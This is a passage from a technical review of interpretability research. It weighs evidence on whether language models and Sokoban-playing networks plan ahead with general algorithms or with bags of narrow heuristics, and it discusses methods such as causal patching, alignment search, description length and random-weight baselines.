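
where dᵥ is the direction that stores the word and eᵥ is the direction that the "say v" feature reads. One matrix of 2,500 entries would handle all 5,000 words. But if training had built 5,000 separate links instead, the graph for any one poem could look the same, with "rabbit" promoting "say rabbit".

### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph traced the final word back to the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. There, features for the rhyme sound activated features for two candidate end words, "rabbit" and "habit", which in turn promoted the final word. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to improvise, combining features for the rhyme and the topic only when the last word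 was due.

The researchers then intervened in Haiku itself, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a "green" feature at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like", and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku chose a transition that suited "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, they added either "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended the line with the added word in 70% of cases. In one example, adding "rabbit" produced a line ending in "hare", so the feature seems to represent a meaning as well as a word.

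This is strong evidence for a plan, because changing the representation changed both the end of the line and the words leading up to it. Some evidence also points to a shared format. The "green" feature came from a different poem, and it fires on the word "green" in many kinds of text, including misspellings. Haiku can apparently use its ordinary representation of a word as a plan, even in a poem where it had no reason to choose that word. But the experiment tested only two words, and if Haiku had learned a separate habit of ending lines with each common rhyme word, it would probably have learned one for "green".

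The evidence for a search procedure is weaker. Lindsey and colleagues interpret the two candidates as a sign that Haiku was planning by considering alternatives. But the same graph could arise if "grab it" activated every associated word that rhymes with it and the most strongly activated one was chosen. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the cross-layer transcoder had missed the features or Haiku had not planned.

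In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested for planning without using a dictionary. They note that the evidence from Haiku rests on a few examples in a closed model, so outsiders cannot reproduce it. In each of 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, they averaged the activations at the end of first lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They then multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the activations at a single token of a new poem. They did the same for 20 pairs of rhyme sounds. In most models, the second line then took the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes.

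To test whether the models prepared for a rhyme, researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to supply that word again. Even without the first line, every model produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance. Topic could explain part of this result, because a line about the night sky may well end in "light" whether or not the model planned it.

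Maar and colleagues found signs of planning without using a transcoder, so transcoders can't be the source of all such signs. They call implicit planning a universal mechanism. Their results show that many models plan, but not that any model uses one mechanism for all rhymes. They built a separate vector for each pair of sounds, so their method would produce a list of sound-specific directions even if a model had a single rhyme variable.

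### Articles, verbs and couplets in Qwen-3

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if its representation of a future word has two effects. The representation must cause the model to produce that word at some point after the next token (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). Being able to read the word from the model's activations is not enough. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", but this would not count as planning because "is" would follow anyway.

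One study tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences in which a small word depends on a later one. In "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a", the more common article, and only the largest model reliably wrote "an". In a similar task about animals leaving a group, models with at least 8 billion parameters always wrote "is" when one animal remained. Smaller models did the arithmetic correctly but still wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

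Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders for each layer and found "accountant" features that were active before the article and fed into "say an" features, which promote "an". Setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five corrected many of the models' errors. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", presumably because "a" is the default and requires no plan. To check whether the "accountant" features raised the probability of "an" directly, they boosted them while freezing all the other features. This hurt as often as it helped, so the intermediate "say an" features matter.

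In rhyming couplets, by contrast, the 14-billion-parameter model's usual circuit involved little preparation, though the model rhymed about 60% of the time. Features that detect the approaching end of a line made the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound from there. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words before the rhyme changed too, but they did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach. Without the replacement, the model often completed these altered lines with the old rhyme.

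This seems to contradict Maar and colleagues, who also studied Qwen-3 models and found backward planning in all of them. A difference in the tests may explain this. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so any hint of the rhyme had to come from the second. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and steered strongly towards the new rhyme while comparing altered and unaltered second lines, which may have hidden a modest difference between the two.

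The couplet circuit also shows that a procedure can be general without planning. The features that detect the end of a line are not tied to a particular rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted them early in the second line, the larger models produced the rhyme more than two words too soon. The transcoders represented a sound such as "-ayed" with one feature for the vowel and another for the final consonant, rather than one feature per word. That looks like a shared format for sounds, and it shows that a sparse dictionary can keep a combination of parts instead of replacing it with a list of whole items.

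Some circuits in the largest models contained features for a particular word before the model wrote that word. For example, a "night" feature helped to produce "in the night". Adding such features to the openings of unrelated children's stories sometimes produced whole phrases such as "a recurring dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and fitted the preceding words to it.

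Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common and useful cases, and do not use one circuit for every task. The uneven results support this conclusion. For instance, the 8-billion-parameter model had mastered "is" and "are" but not "a" and "an".

### Routes in Sokoban

Researchers have gone further with networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The networks learned by trial and reward, with no built-in model of the game. Their hidden activations form a grid that matches the board, with 96 numbers, called channels, for each square. The networks update these numbers several times before every move.

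In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan encoded the same way at every square of the board. They trained linear probes on the activations at a single square to predict the direction from which the player will next enter that square and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

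To check that the network used these routes, they built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the player. They changed the network's activations to mark the short path as unused and the first step of the long path as planned. The player then took the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of the network's three layers they changed, compared with about 30% when they changed the activations in random directions. The equivalent change to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases. When they made the player stand still for five moves, the decoded plan predicted the player's later actions better, as expected if the network was still working on the plan. Their evidence for how the plans develop was mostly visual. Several routes seemed to grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and to change when they met an obstacle.

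Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced that growth to the weights of another network of the same design. They found that individual channels hold the plan, so reading it requires no probe. When a "right" channel is active at a square, a box there will move right. Some channels store moves to be made much later, so the plan can include two boxes crossing the same square in different directions at different times. Clearing the memory of the 59 channels that hold routes reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%.

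The operations on these plans are kernels, small grids of weights that the network applies at every square:

- Extension kernels lengthen a route by one square, in the same direction or, more weakly, round a corner.
- Walls produce negative activations, which the same kernels pass back along the route, erasing it and allowing an alternative to grow.
- Other kernels make competing directions suppress each other until one wins.

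Taufeeque and colleagues tested each claim with an intervention. When they forced the activation at a wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. When they removed the kernels that make two directions compete, both routes stayed active. After they multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, a network trained on boards 10 squares wide solved one 40 squares wide, although they also had to replace its output layer with a simpler one to fit the larger board. They found the same kinds of kernels in four other networks trained from different random starts.

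This is evidence for a procedure, but some of the procedure's generality comes from the network's design, because a network that applies the same kernels at every square can hardly learn a separate extension rule for each one. Nothing forces a language model to treat "rabbit" and "green" alike. The kernels are also narrow rules, such as "if a box will move right from here, it will probably move right from the next square too". Repeated across the board, these rules carry out a search, so the Sokoban network is both running a procedure and applying many narrow rules.

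### What word-specific features leave open

| Evidence | Plan for this case | Shared format | Shared procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhymes in Haiku | strong | some, from two added words | open |
| Rhymes in 23 open models | good for rhyme sounds | open | open |
| Articles and verbs in Qwen-3 | good in larger models | open | open, with uneven results across tasks |
| Couplets in Qwen-3 | holds the rhyme but rarely prepares for it | some, for sounds | a shared way to fetch a rhyme, not a search |
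| Sokoban, Bush and colleagues | strong | strong | suggestive |
| Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues | strong | strong | good, though the analysis is partial |

There is a serious case that language models rely on separate associations. In training text, "carrot" often appears near "rabbit", and "accountant" often follows "an". A model could learn to link each context to a likely word, and each word to the phrases that usually precede it. An attribution graph would then show context features activating "rabbit", and "rabbit" promoting both "like" and the final word, as in Haiku. Suppressing or adding "rabbit" would also have the same effects as in Haiku, because the word would still be an intermediate step.

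A single graph that links "accountant" directly to "an" isn't enough to tell whether the model uses a general rule. The link might be one of hundreds that the model learned noun by noun, or it might depend on the general property of starting with a vowel sound. If the transcoder absorbed this property into its "accountant" feature, the graph would show a direct link in both cases.

The lack of a "planner" feature is also weak evidence against a planner, because features describe activations and a procedure lies mainly in the weights that transform them. A dictionary trained on the Sokoban network's activations might include features for directions or whole routes, but not for the extension kernels. A component that was active in every line of verse would also be unlikely to get its own sparse feature, because the dictionary could include it in its constant term without a sparsity penalty.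 And if the procedure worked by changing attention patterns, a graph with frozen attention would leave it out. Lindsey and colleagues met this problem in a different task, where "antonym" features seemed to affect the answer by redirecting attention.

Dictionaries also miss features they should contain. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 on Chinese measure words, which work like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread" and depend on the noun that follows. They found features for the coming noun, but often none for the particular measure word. Yet swapping the noun features between sentences changed the measure word as expected in up to 52% of cases, and the effect fell by about half when they blocked the later layers from responding. Those layers evidently helped choose the measure word, even where the transcoders had no feature for it.

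The uneven abilities of the Qwen-3 models are better evidence against a general planner than a missing feature is, because they appear in the models' behaviour. Even so, a general planner can fail on one task because it lacks the right input, and that failure would look the same as having no planner. In Spanish, where the article depends on the gender of the coming noun, the models chose "la" correctly at most 60% of the time. Few features for the noun were active beforehand, so a planner may not have received the noun it needed. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the models are simply weaker in Spanish.

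## Tests on the model: shared variables, new inputs and description length

For both addition and planning, it is still unclear whether many narrow parts depend on one common quantity. The most direct test is to change that quantity inside the model and see whether everything that should depend on it changes too.

### Changing a shared variable

Suppose a model has read "28 + 37 =" and seems to encode the sum, 65, along a few directions in its residual stream. An experimenter changes the encoding to 68 and lets the model continue. If the later layers all use this encoding, each later neuron should respond as it normally does when the sum is 68, and the model should answer 68. If separate rules work directly from 28 and 37, the change should not affect them, so some neurons would respond as if the sum were 68 and others as if it were still 65.

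No single shift tests every neuron. Moving the sum from 65 to 68 should turn off neurons for odd sums and for sums ending in 5, but a neuron for sums from 57 to 73 should stay active under either account. Moving the sum from 65 to 75 should turn off only the range neuron. Moving it from 65 to 98 changes both the last digit and the range, and a patchwork of rules might then produce 68 or 95.

The simplest way to change the encoding is to copy it from another prompt whose sum is 68, such as "41 + 27 =". The experimenter should repeat this with other pairs that have the same sum, because an effect that varies with the pair would mean the directions hold more than the sum. The experimenter should then compare each later neuron's activation with its average on unaltered prompts whose sum is 68. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix patching measured the effect on the answer, so it doesn't show whether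 the later neurons all changed together.

Either outcome can mislead. If nothing changes, the model may hold a second copy of the sum elsewhere, or components that are normally inactive may take over. If everything shifts together, the later layers do share a quantity, but a large set of rules may have computed it. In Othello-GPT, for instance, editing the encoded board changes which moves the model predicts to be legal, although local rules probably compute that board.

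### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

Researchers also have to find the directions that hold the variable, often with distributed alignment search (DAS). They propose an algorithm, choose one of its intermediate values, and train a map that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, a few of which they reserve for that value. They swap the reserved coordinates between two inputs, convert the results back into activations, and run the rest of the network. Training adjusts the map to make the network's output match what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps for which the outputs match.

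This search can fail in the opposite way to a sparse dictionary, by fitting one algorithm to a network that doesn't use it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
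- Every layer can lead to every output, given suitable activations.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The second and third conditions suggest why the theorem holds. Since each input has its own activations, a complicated enough map can in effect identify the input from its activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and set the activations so that the network outputs that answer. The map then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting, and their theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

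Their experiments suggest that researchers can come close. In one task, the model might read that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to supply the name "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate value, which records whether the giver was the first or second person named. The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, the smallest of which never learn the task. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm fitted all of them perfectly before training, when their weights were still random. This goes further than the finding that several explanations can fit one small XOR network, because these untrained networks could not do the task.

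Linear maps, which could only rotate or reflect the activations, gave more believable results. In the largest Pythia model, their score rose roughly in step with the model's performance. They can handle a number stored on a circle, because a circle lies in a plane and a linear map can isolate that plane. But a linear map may miss a variable that the network stores in some other way, while a more flexible map may find a variable that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these risks. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

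### When a single direction misleads

Limiting the search to a single direction does not remove the problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden neurons:

h = (x, 0, x)
y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The third neuron carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0.

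Suppose the direction that points equally along the first two neurons is patched from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the desired effect, although neither neuron normally carries the signal from input to output. The patch uses the variation in the first neuron to switch on the second.

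Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. They used DAS to look for a direction that records the order of the names, first among the neurons of one MLP layer and then in the residual stream just after it. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. If a patch removed more than 100%, the model preferred the wrong name on average.

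| What the researchers patched | Preference removed | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

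The disconnected part of a direction is the part that has no effect on what comes next. This layer has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its activation space are disconnected. For the residual stream, the researchers counted a part as disconnected if it is not read by the three attention heads that use the name order. The MLP direction fails two checks that the residual-stream direction passes. It loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues could also find an MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

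Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a good direction can have a large disconnected part. They apply the removal test to the third neuron of the copying network, which both groups accept as carrying the signal. Without its disconnected part, that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching it from input 5 into input 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the good direction would count as an illusion.

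The example's result depends on how the direction is scaled. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a direction of length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only about 0.45. With length 1, a direct calculation gives an output of exactly 5, so the third neuron passes. Wu and colleagues write instead that rescaling would make the supposed illusion larger. The misleading direction also passes, because the output of a one-output network depends on only one direction, and removing the disconnected part always leaves that direction. The copying network therefore can't show whether the removal test is sound.

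Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. GPT-2 Small gets about 92% of these sentences right, so they conclude that a patch that switches only 4% of its answers has found nothing. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a signal and that three with this much effect would change the answer. But their measure can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name fell from 50.5% to 50.25%, the measure would count this as losing half the preference.

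In another experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the other fact's answer. That objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, because its test sentences had new names, places and wording.

Both groups nevertheless trust the direction in the residual stream. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the best direction in the residual stream scored 70% and the best in the MLP scored 4%. Whether the MLP result is an illusion or a failed search, a researcher should not report the MLP direction as a variable the model uses.

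To test for the encoded sum, it is safest to fit a simple map to the activations, not to the answers the experimenter hopes to see. A helix fitted to number representations, for instance, cannot learn addition. The experimenter should then repeat the test with shuffled numbers, with an untrained copy of the model, and with a deliberately wrong algorithm. If these controls score nearly as well as the real test, the result probably comes from the map rather than the model.

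The map should also work for values left out of the fitting. An experimenter might fit it without any sums from 60 to 69 and then try to write 68. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps scored poorly on a comparable test, where the names in the test sentences were different from those in training. Comparing a single-direction patch with a patch of the whole layer is also useful. If only the single-direction patch changes the answer, it may have activated something that the model doesn't normally use.

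### Predicting answers to new inputs

A researcher can also use an explanation to predict the model's answers to inputs that were not used in the analysis, though they may have been in the training data. If the model uses a general algorithm, the parts already identified should handle the new inputs in the same way, and errors should come from imprecision in a shared quantity. If it uses a bag of heuristics, errors should cluster where a rule is missing or misfires.

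Choosing the new inputs at random makes the test too easy. If the analysis includes 36 + 59 and the test includes 37 + 59, a rule for numbers near 36 covers both. A better test withholds a whole block of inputs, such as every sum whose first number is in the forties, or a whole format, such as word problems.

The researcher should also predict specific wrong answers before running the model. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answers about 9,800 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and a researcher can predict those answers by doing the sums, without knowing how the model adds. The 200 or so wrong answers are more useful for comparing explanations.

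Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) provide early evidence in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that an explanation can match a model on familiar inputs but diverge from it on new ones. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and at most ten levels of nesting. The models seemed to work out how deeply each bracket was nested, then attend to the most recent one that was still open.

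The researchers used 1,000 training strings to build two kinds of simplified attention step, then compared the results with the original models. One kind grouped the activations into clusters and replaced each activation with the center of its cluster. The other kept only the few directions along which the activations varied most. On familiar bracket patterns, four directions were enough to reproduce nearly all the original models' predictions. On new patterns, the original models were still almost always right, but the simplified versions disagreed with them much more often.

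Clustering turns a continuous quantity into a list of cases, as a sparse dictionary can, so the clustering result is relevant to the dispute over heuristics. Someone who mistook the list for the mechanism would have underestimated how well the model handles new patterns. A third simplification forced the model to attend to exactly one bracket, as a simple algorithm would. This version did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training, so someone relying on it would have overestimated how well the original handles them.

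A simplified version of the model with eight directions helped to explain the original's mistakes at familiar depths, where both tended to go wrong by attending to brackets two levels too deep or too shallow. This explanation stopped working at greater depths, where the two made different errors. The simplified version did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in somewhat larger models that they trained on Java and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was widest where a model had to repeat a name from earlier in the program. In the worst case, simplifying one attention head reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and 61% on another language. More deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap. The models were still small, and the researchers did not test sparse dictionaries, which also depend on the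 sample of text used to train them.

A wrong prediction can rule out an explanation, but even perfect predictions aren't enough to tell two algorithms apart if they give the same answer on every input, as the three adding machines do below 100. Different algorithms can also make the same mistakes. For example, either a rotation or a set of rules could explain why GPT-J's wrong answers are often off by ten.

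### Comparing description lengths

Two explanations can make the same predictions but differ in length. If both are equally accurate about the model's internal steps, a much shorter one that covers many parts at once suggests a general algorithm.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, show how this can work. They studied a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59 using the Pizza algorithm. Researchers already knew that the 512 neurons in its MLP layer together take an angle halfway between those of the two numbers and double it. But the evidence came from running the layer on every input, which doesn't explain how the neurons do this.

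Yip and colleagues found a pattern across the neurons. Each one responds mainly to one of four frequencies, k. It also has a phase, φ, which determines where on the circle it responds most strongly, and the phase of its effect on the output is almost exactly 2φ. Apart from a factor that depends on the distance between the two numbers, a neuron adds roughly this much to the score of each possible answer c:

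w · ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ)

This is the area of a rectangle whose width is w and whose height is the rest of the expression. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the rectangles for one frequency together approximate the area under a curve:

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs once around the circle, and the right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Someone who plotted the neurons separately could write 512 rules, each for a different half of the circle. The shorter account, that the neurons carry out numerical integration, explains why their contributions add up to the correct answer.

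The alternative is to run the layer on all 3,481 pairs of numbers and record what it does. Yip and colleagues compare this record with the integral by how much computation it takes to guarantee something about the layer's behaviour on every input. The computation using the full record grows with the number of inputs multiplied by the size of the layer, while the computation using the integral grows roughly with the sum of the two.

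The saving is possible because the formula gives the exact area under the curve, so it remains only to limit how far the rectangles can differ from it. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2. A rectangle of width δ centered on its phase therefore differs from the curve by at most

2 · δ²/4 = δ²/2

Adding up such limits for all the neurons, plus a correction wherever the output phase is not exactly 2φ, gives a limit on the total error. The calculation doesn't involve a, b or c, so it covers every sum at once. (Yip and colleagues apply it to the non-linear half of the ReLU function and treat the linear half separately.)

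The shorter account has an advantage under this method only if the pattern it describes is real. If the neurons' input and output phases were unrelated, the corrections would be too large for the guarantee to be useful, and researchers would have to go back to trying every input.

For the four frequencies, the guaranteed limit on the error was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size. Any limit below 100% gives some information about the layer. The actual error, measured by trying every input, was 3% to 5%. Much of the difference arises because errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and the researchers had no efficient way to account for this. The short account therefore guarantees much less accuracy than the full record shows, so the two are not yet being compared at equal accuracy.

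The short account also omits part of the mechanism. The Pizza formula fits the network's scores with an R² of 0.86, but the Clock formula fits them with an R² of 0.98. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker component at twice the main frequency in most neurons. This component strengthens the right answer when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, where the Pizza algorithm is weakest. Including it makes the description longer but more accurate.

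Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starts. In 100 of them, each neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. Across those 100 networks, the approximation errors were below 10% for 82% of network-frequency pairs.

Description length can mislead if it leaves out exceptions, such as the effect of "@@" on Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaks, or any map between an algorithm and a network, which can be much more complicated than the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues note that a similar measure proposed for probes did not settle how complex a probe should be.

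Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula for GPT-J's neurons allows a rough comparison of description lengths in a language model. It has 27 adjustable numbers per neuron, or about 124,000 for the 4,587 neurons they kept. A table of each neuron's activation on all 10,000 sums would need almost 46 million. The formula is far shorter than the table, but it preserved only about 75% of the model's performance.

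But this formula describes each neuron separately, so the saving doesn't show that the neurons belong to one mechanism. A rule that predicted most neurons' settings from a few shared numbers, like the one relating φ to 2φ, would be stronger evidence that they do. If researchers searched thoroughly and found no such rule, the heuristics view would become more plausible, although they might have missed the right pattern.

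## Checks on the tool: known mechanisms and rival decompositions

A tool's failure to find a shared mechanism is weak evidence that none exists unless the tool can find such mechanisms in networks known to contain them. Researchers can check this by applying the tool to networks whose mechanisms they chose.

### Planting an algorithm and a table

Two small invented networks show how such a check works. Both add two digits from 0 to 9. Inputs u₀ to u₉ represent the first digit and v₀ to v₉ the second. For 3 + 4, u₃ and v₄ are 1 and the other eighteen inputs are 0. Each network outputs a score for each total from 0 to 18.

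The table network has 100 neurons, one for each pair of digits. The neuron for 3 and 4 is

ReLU(2u₃ + 2v₄ − 3)

This equals 1 for 3 + 4 and 0 for every other sum, and the neuron adds its value to the score for 7.

In the other network, every neuron reads the same total, s, which is a weighted sum of the twenty inputs. It has 19 neurons of the form ReLU(s − k), with k running from −1 to 17. The score for 7 is

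ReLU(s − 6) − 2·ReLU(s − 7) + ReLU(s − 8)

which is 1 when s is 7 and 0 for any other total.

The two networks give identical outputs for all 100 sums. A transcoder learns only from a layer's inputs and outputs, so from the same random start it would learn the same dictionary for both networks. An analyst who relied on that dictionary alone would reach the wrong verdict about one of them. Removing neurons distinguishes them. The table network gets one sum wrong without its neuron for 3 and 4, while the other network gets all 79 sums with totals above 5 wrong without its neuron for k = 5.

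Layers in real models rarely match this exactly, so a useful control needs many networks with known mechanisms. Researchers can set the weights by hand or plant a mechanism through training. If they give every pair of inputs a random answer, there is no formula to learn and the network has to store the answers. For a general algorithm, they can use modular addition, where others have already traced the mechanism in detail. They should also plant bags of overlapping rules, because a network that only stores answers is an extreme case. Analysts should then apply the tool without knowing which network is which, using a definition of "bag of heuristics" that they fixed beforehand.

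The results show how much a verdict of "bag" should count:

odds after the verdict = odds before × (share of planted bags called bags) ÷ (share of planted algorithms called bags)

Suppose analysts label 90% of the planted bags of heuristics as bags, but also 60% of the planted algorithms. A "bag" label then multiplies the odds that the mechanism is a bag by only 1.5, so someone who thought the two equally likely would now put the probability of a bag at 60%. If the analysts had mislabelled only 10% of the algorithms, that probability would be 90%.

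### What existing test networks provide

Existing test networks supply parts of this experiment. The absolute-value and XOR networks prove that a transcoder's description of a network can include lookup-table entries even when the network has none, but a few examples aren't enough to estimate how often transcoders make this error.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) measured fragmentation more directly in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They used GPT-2 Small's circuit for choosing between two names, which earlier researchers had traced. They labelled each sentence with the two names and their order, and used the labels to build a reference dictionary. This dictionary reconstructed the relevant activations well and let them edit the model's answers.

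The order of the names has only two possible values, but SAEs trained on the same task tended to learn many more than two features for such properties, often without a clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues reproduced this in toy models. They also found the opposite problem, in which an SAE learned only the stronger of two relevant concepts, even when it was only slightly stronger. The reference dictionary depends on labels that people chose, so a mismatch does not always mean the SAE is wrong.

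*Sparse Transformer* uses a testbed closer to ordinary language, a five-layer model with 8,192 MLP neurons in each layer, trained on short children's stories. Only the eight strongest neurons can be active at once, which pushes each neuron to specialize. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model correctly judged whether the neuron was active on a piece of text 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary network that predicts text equally well. About 12 neurons were usually enough to reproduce a single prediction.

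Because the neurons are known, researchers can check whether a dictionary recovers them. The transcoder did better than the SAE in this test, but the test provides little evidence about splitting. Both dictionaries had exactly 8,192 features, the true number of neurons, and the score counted only the closest feature for each neuron, so it would have missed extra fragments. Repeating the test with 100,000 features and counting how many correspond to each neuron would measure splitting.

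A second experiment is more informative about neuron-by-neuron analysis. The researchers trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. When a sparse neuron was active, about 20 neurons in the imitation accounted for 80% of the activity associated with it. Each of those 20 drew on about 150 sparse neurons. A catalogue of the imitation's neurons would therefore split each sparse neuron across many entries and mix it with others. These figures depend on how much the layer was compressed, so they are not estimates for Llama 3 8B.

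The testbed provides only half of the proposed control, because its neurons are known but nobody planted a general algorithm or a table in it. Its design also favours narrow parts.

Success on small networks may not carry over to large ones, for several reasons. As with the animal-drawing network, a dictionary for a single task has more room to split features than one for a large model. Large models may also have several mechanisms for the same job, so removing one has little effect. Researchers can adjust a tool until it finds a mechanism they planted, but they have no known mechanism to guide them when they study an unfamiliar model. Even a simple baseline can give different results at different scales.

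### Networks with random weights

The simplest baseline is a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomized versions. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomized everything else. They also used the models as they were before training.

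They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from examples of text that activated it. The model then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts were the ones that activated the feature.

In the largest model, the explanation scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped. The gap was wider in the 70-million-parameter model, so testing only small models would have given more confidence in these scores. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activations also often failed to separate trained from randomized networks. As a control, the researchers replaced the trained model's token vectors with random noise, using new noise each time a token appeared, and the explanation scores fell close to chance.

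The SAE features in the randomized networks mostly responded to one token or a few, even in late layers, while those in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in deeper layers. A random network still gives the same token the same starting vector each time, and its layers may preserve or strengthen that pattern. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE could be describing this simple processing correctly.

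The revised paper concludes that high average scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found learned computations, and it recommends routinely comparing results with those from randomized networks. It explicitly does not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in randomized ones.

A random network can produce a long list of narrow features with sensible labels without having learned either rules or an algorithm, which is a further reason to distrust such lists. Ablation evidence is safer, because a random network has no arithmetic ability to damage. A researcher could run Nikankin and colleagues' rule-matching program on a randomized Llama 3 8B to see how much of the 91% match rate arises without learning.

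### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, which carry out the computation, and has different biases from a sparse dictionary. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version that splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original. For each input, the method estimates which components matter most and trains those few to reproduce the network's output on their own. It also penalizes high-rank components, which act on many independent directions. The aim is the shortest possible description of the components used on each input.

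*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses smaller parts. Each is a rank-one matrix, which reads one direction v and writes one direction u, so that a weight matrix becomes

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₘvₘᵀ

A small helper network predicts each part's importance on each input as a number g between 0 and 1. Training pushes g towards 0. It also multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay nearly the same. If a part has g = 0, the output must therefore barely change whether that part is off, half on or fully on. This version recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks it was tested on. Researchers still have to assemble larger mechanisms from the rank-one parts afterwards.

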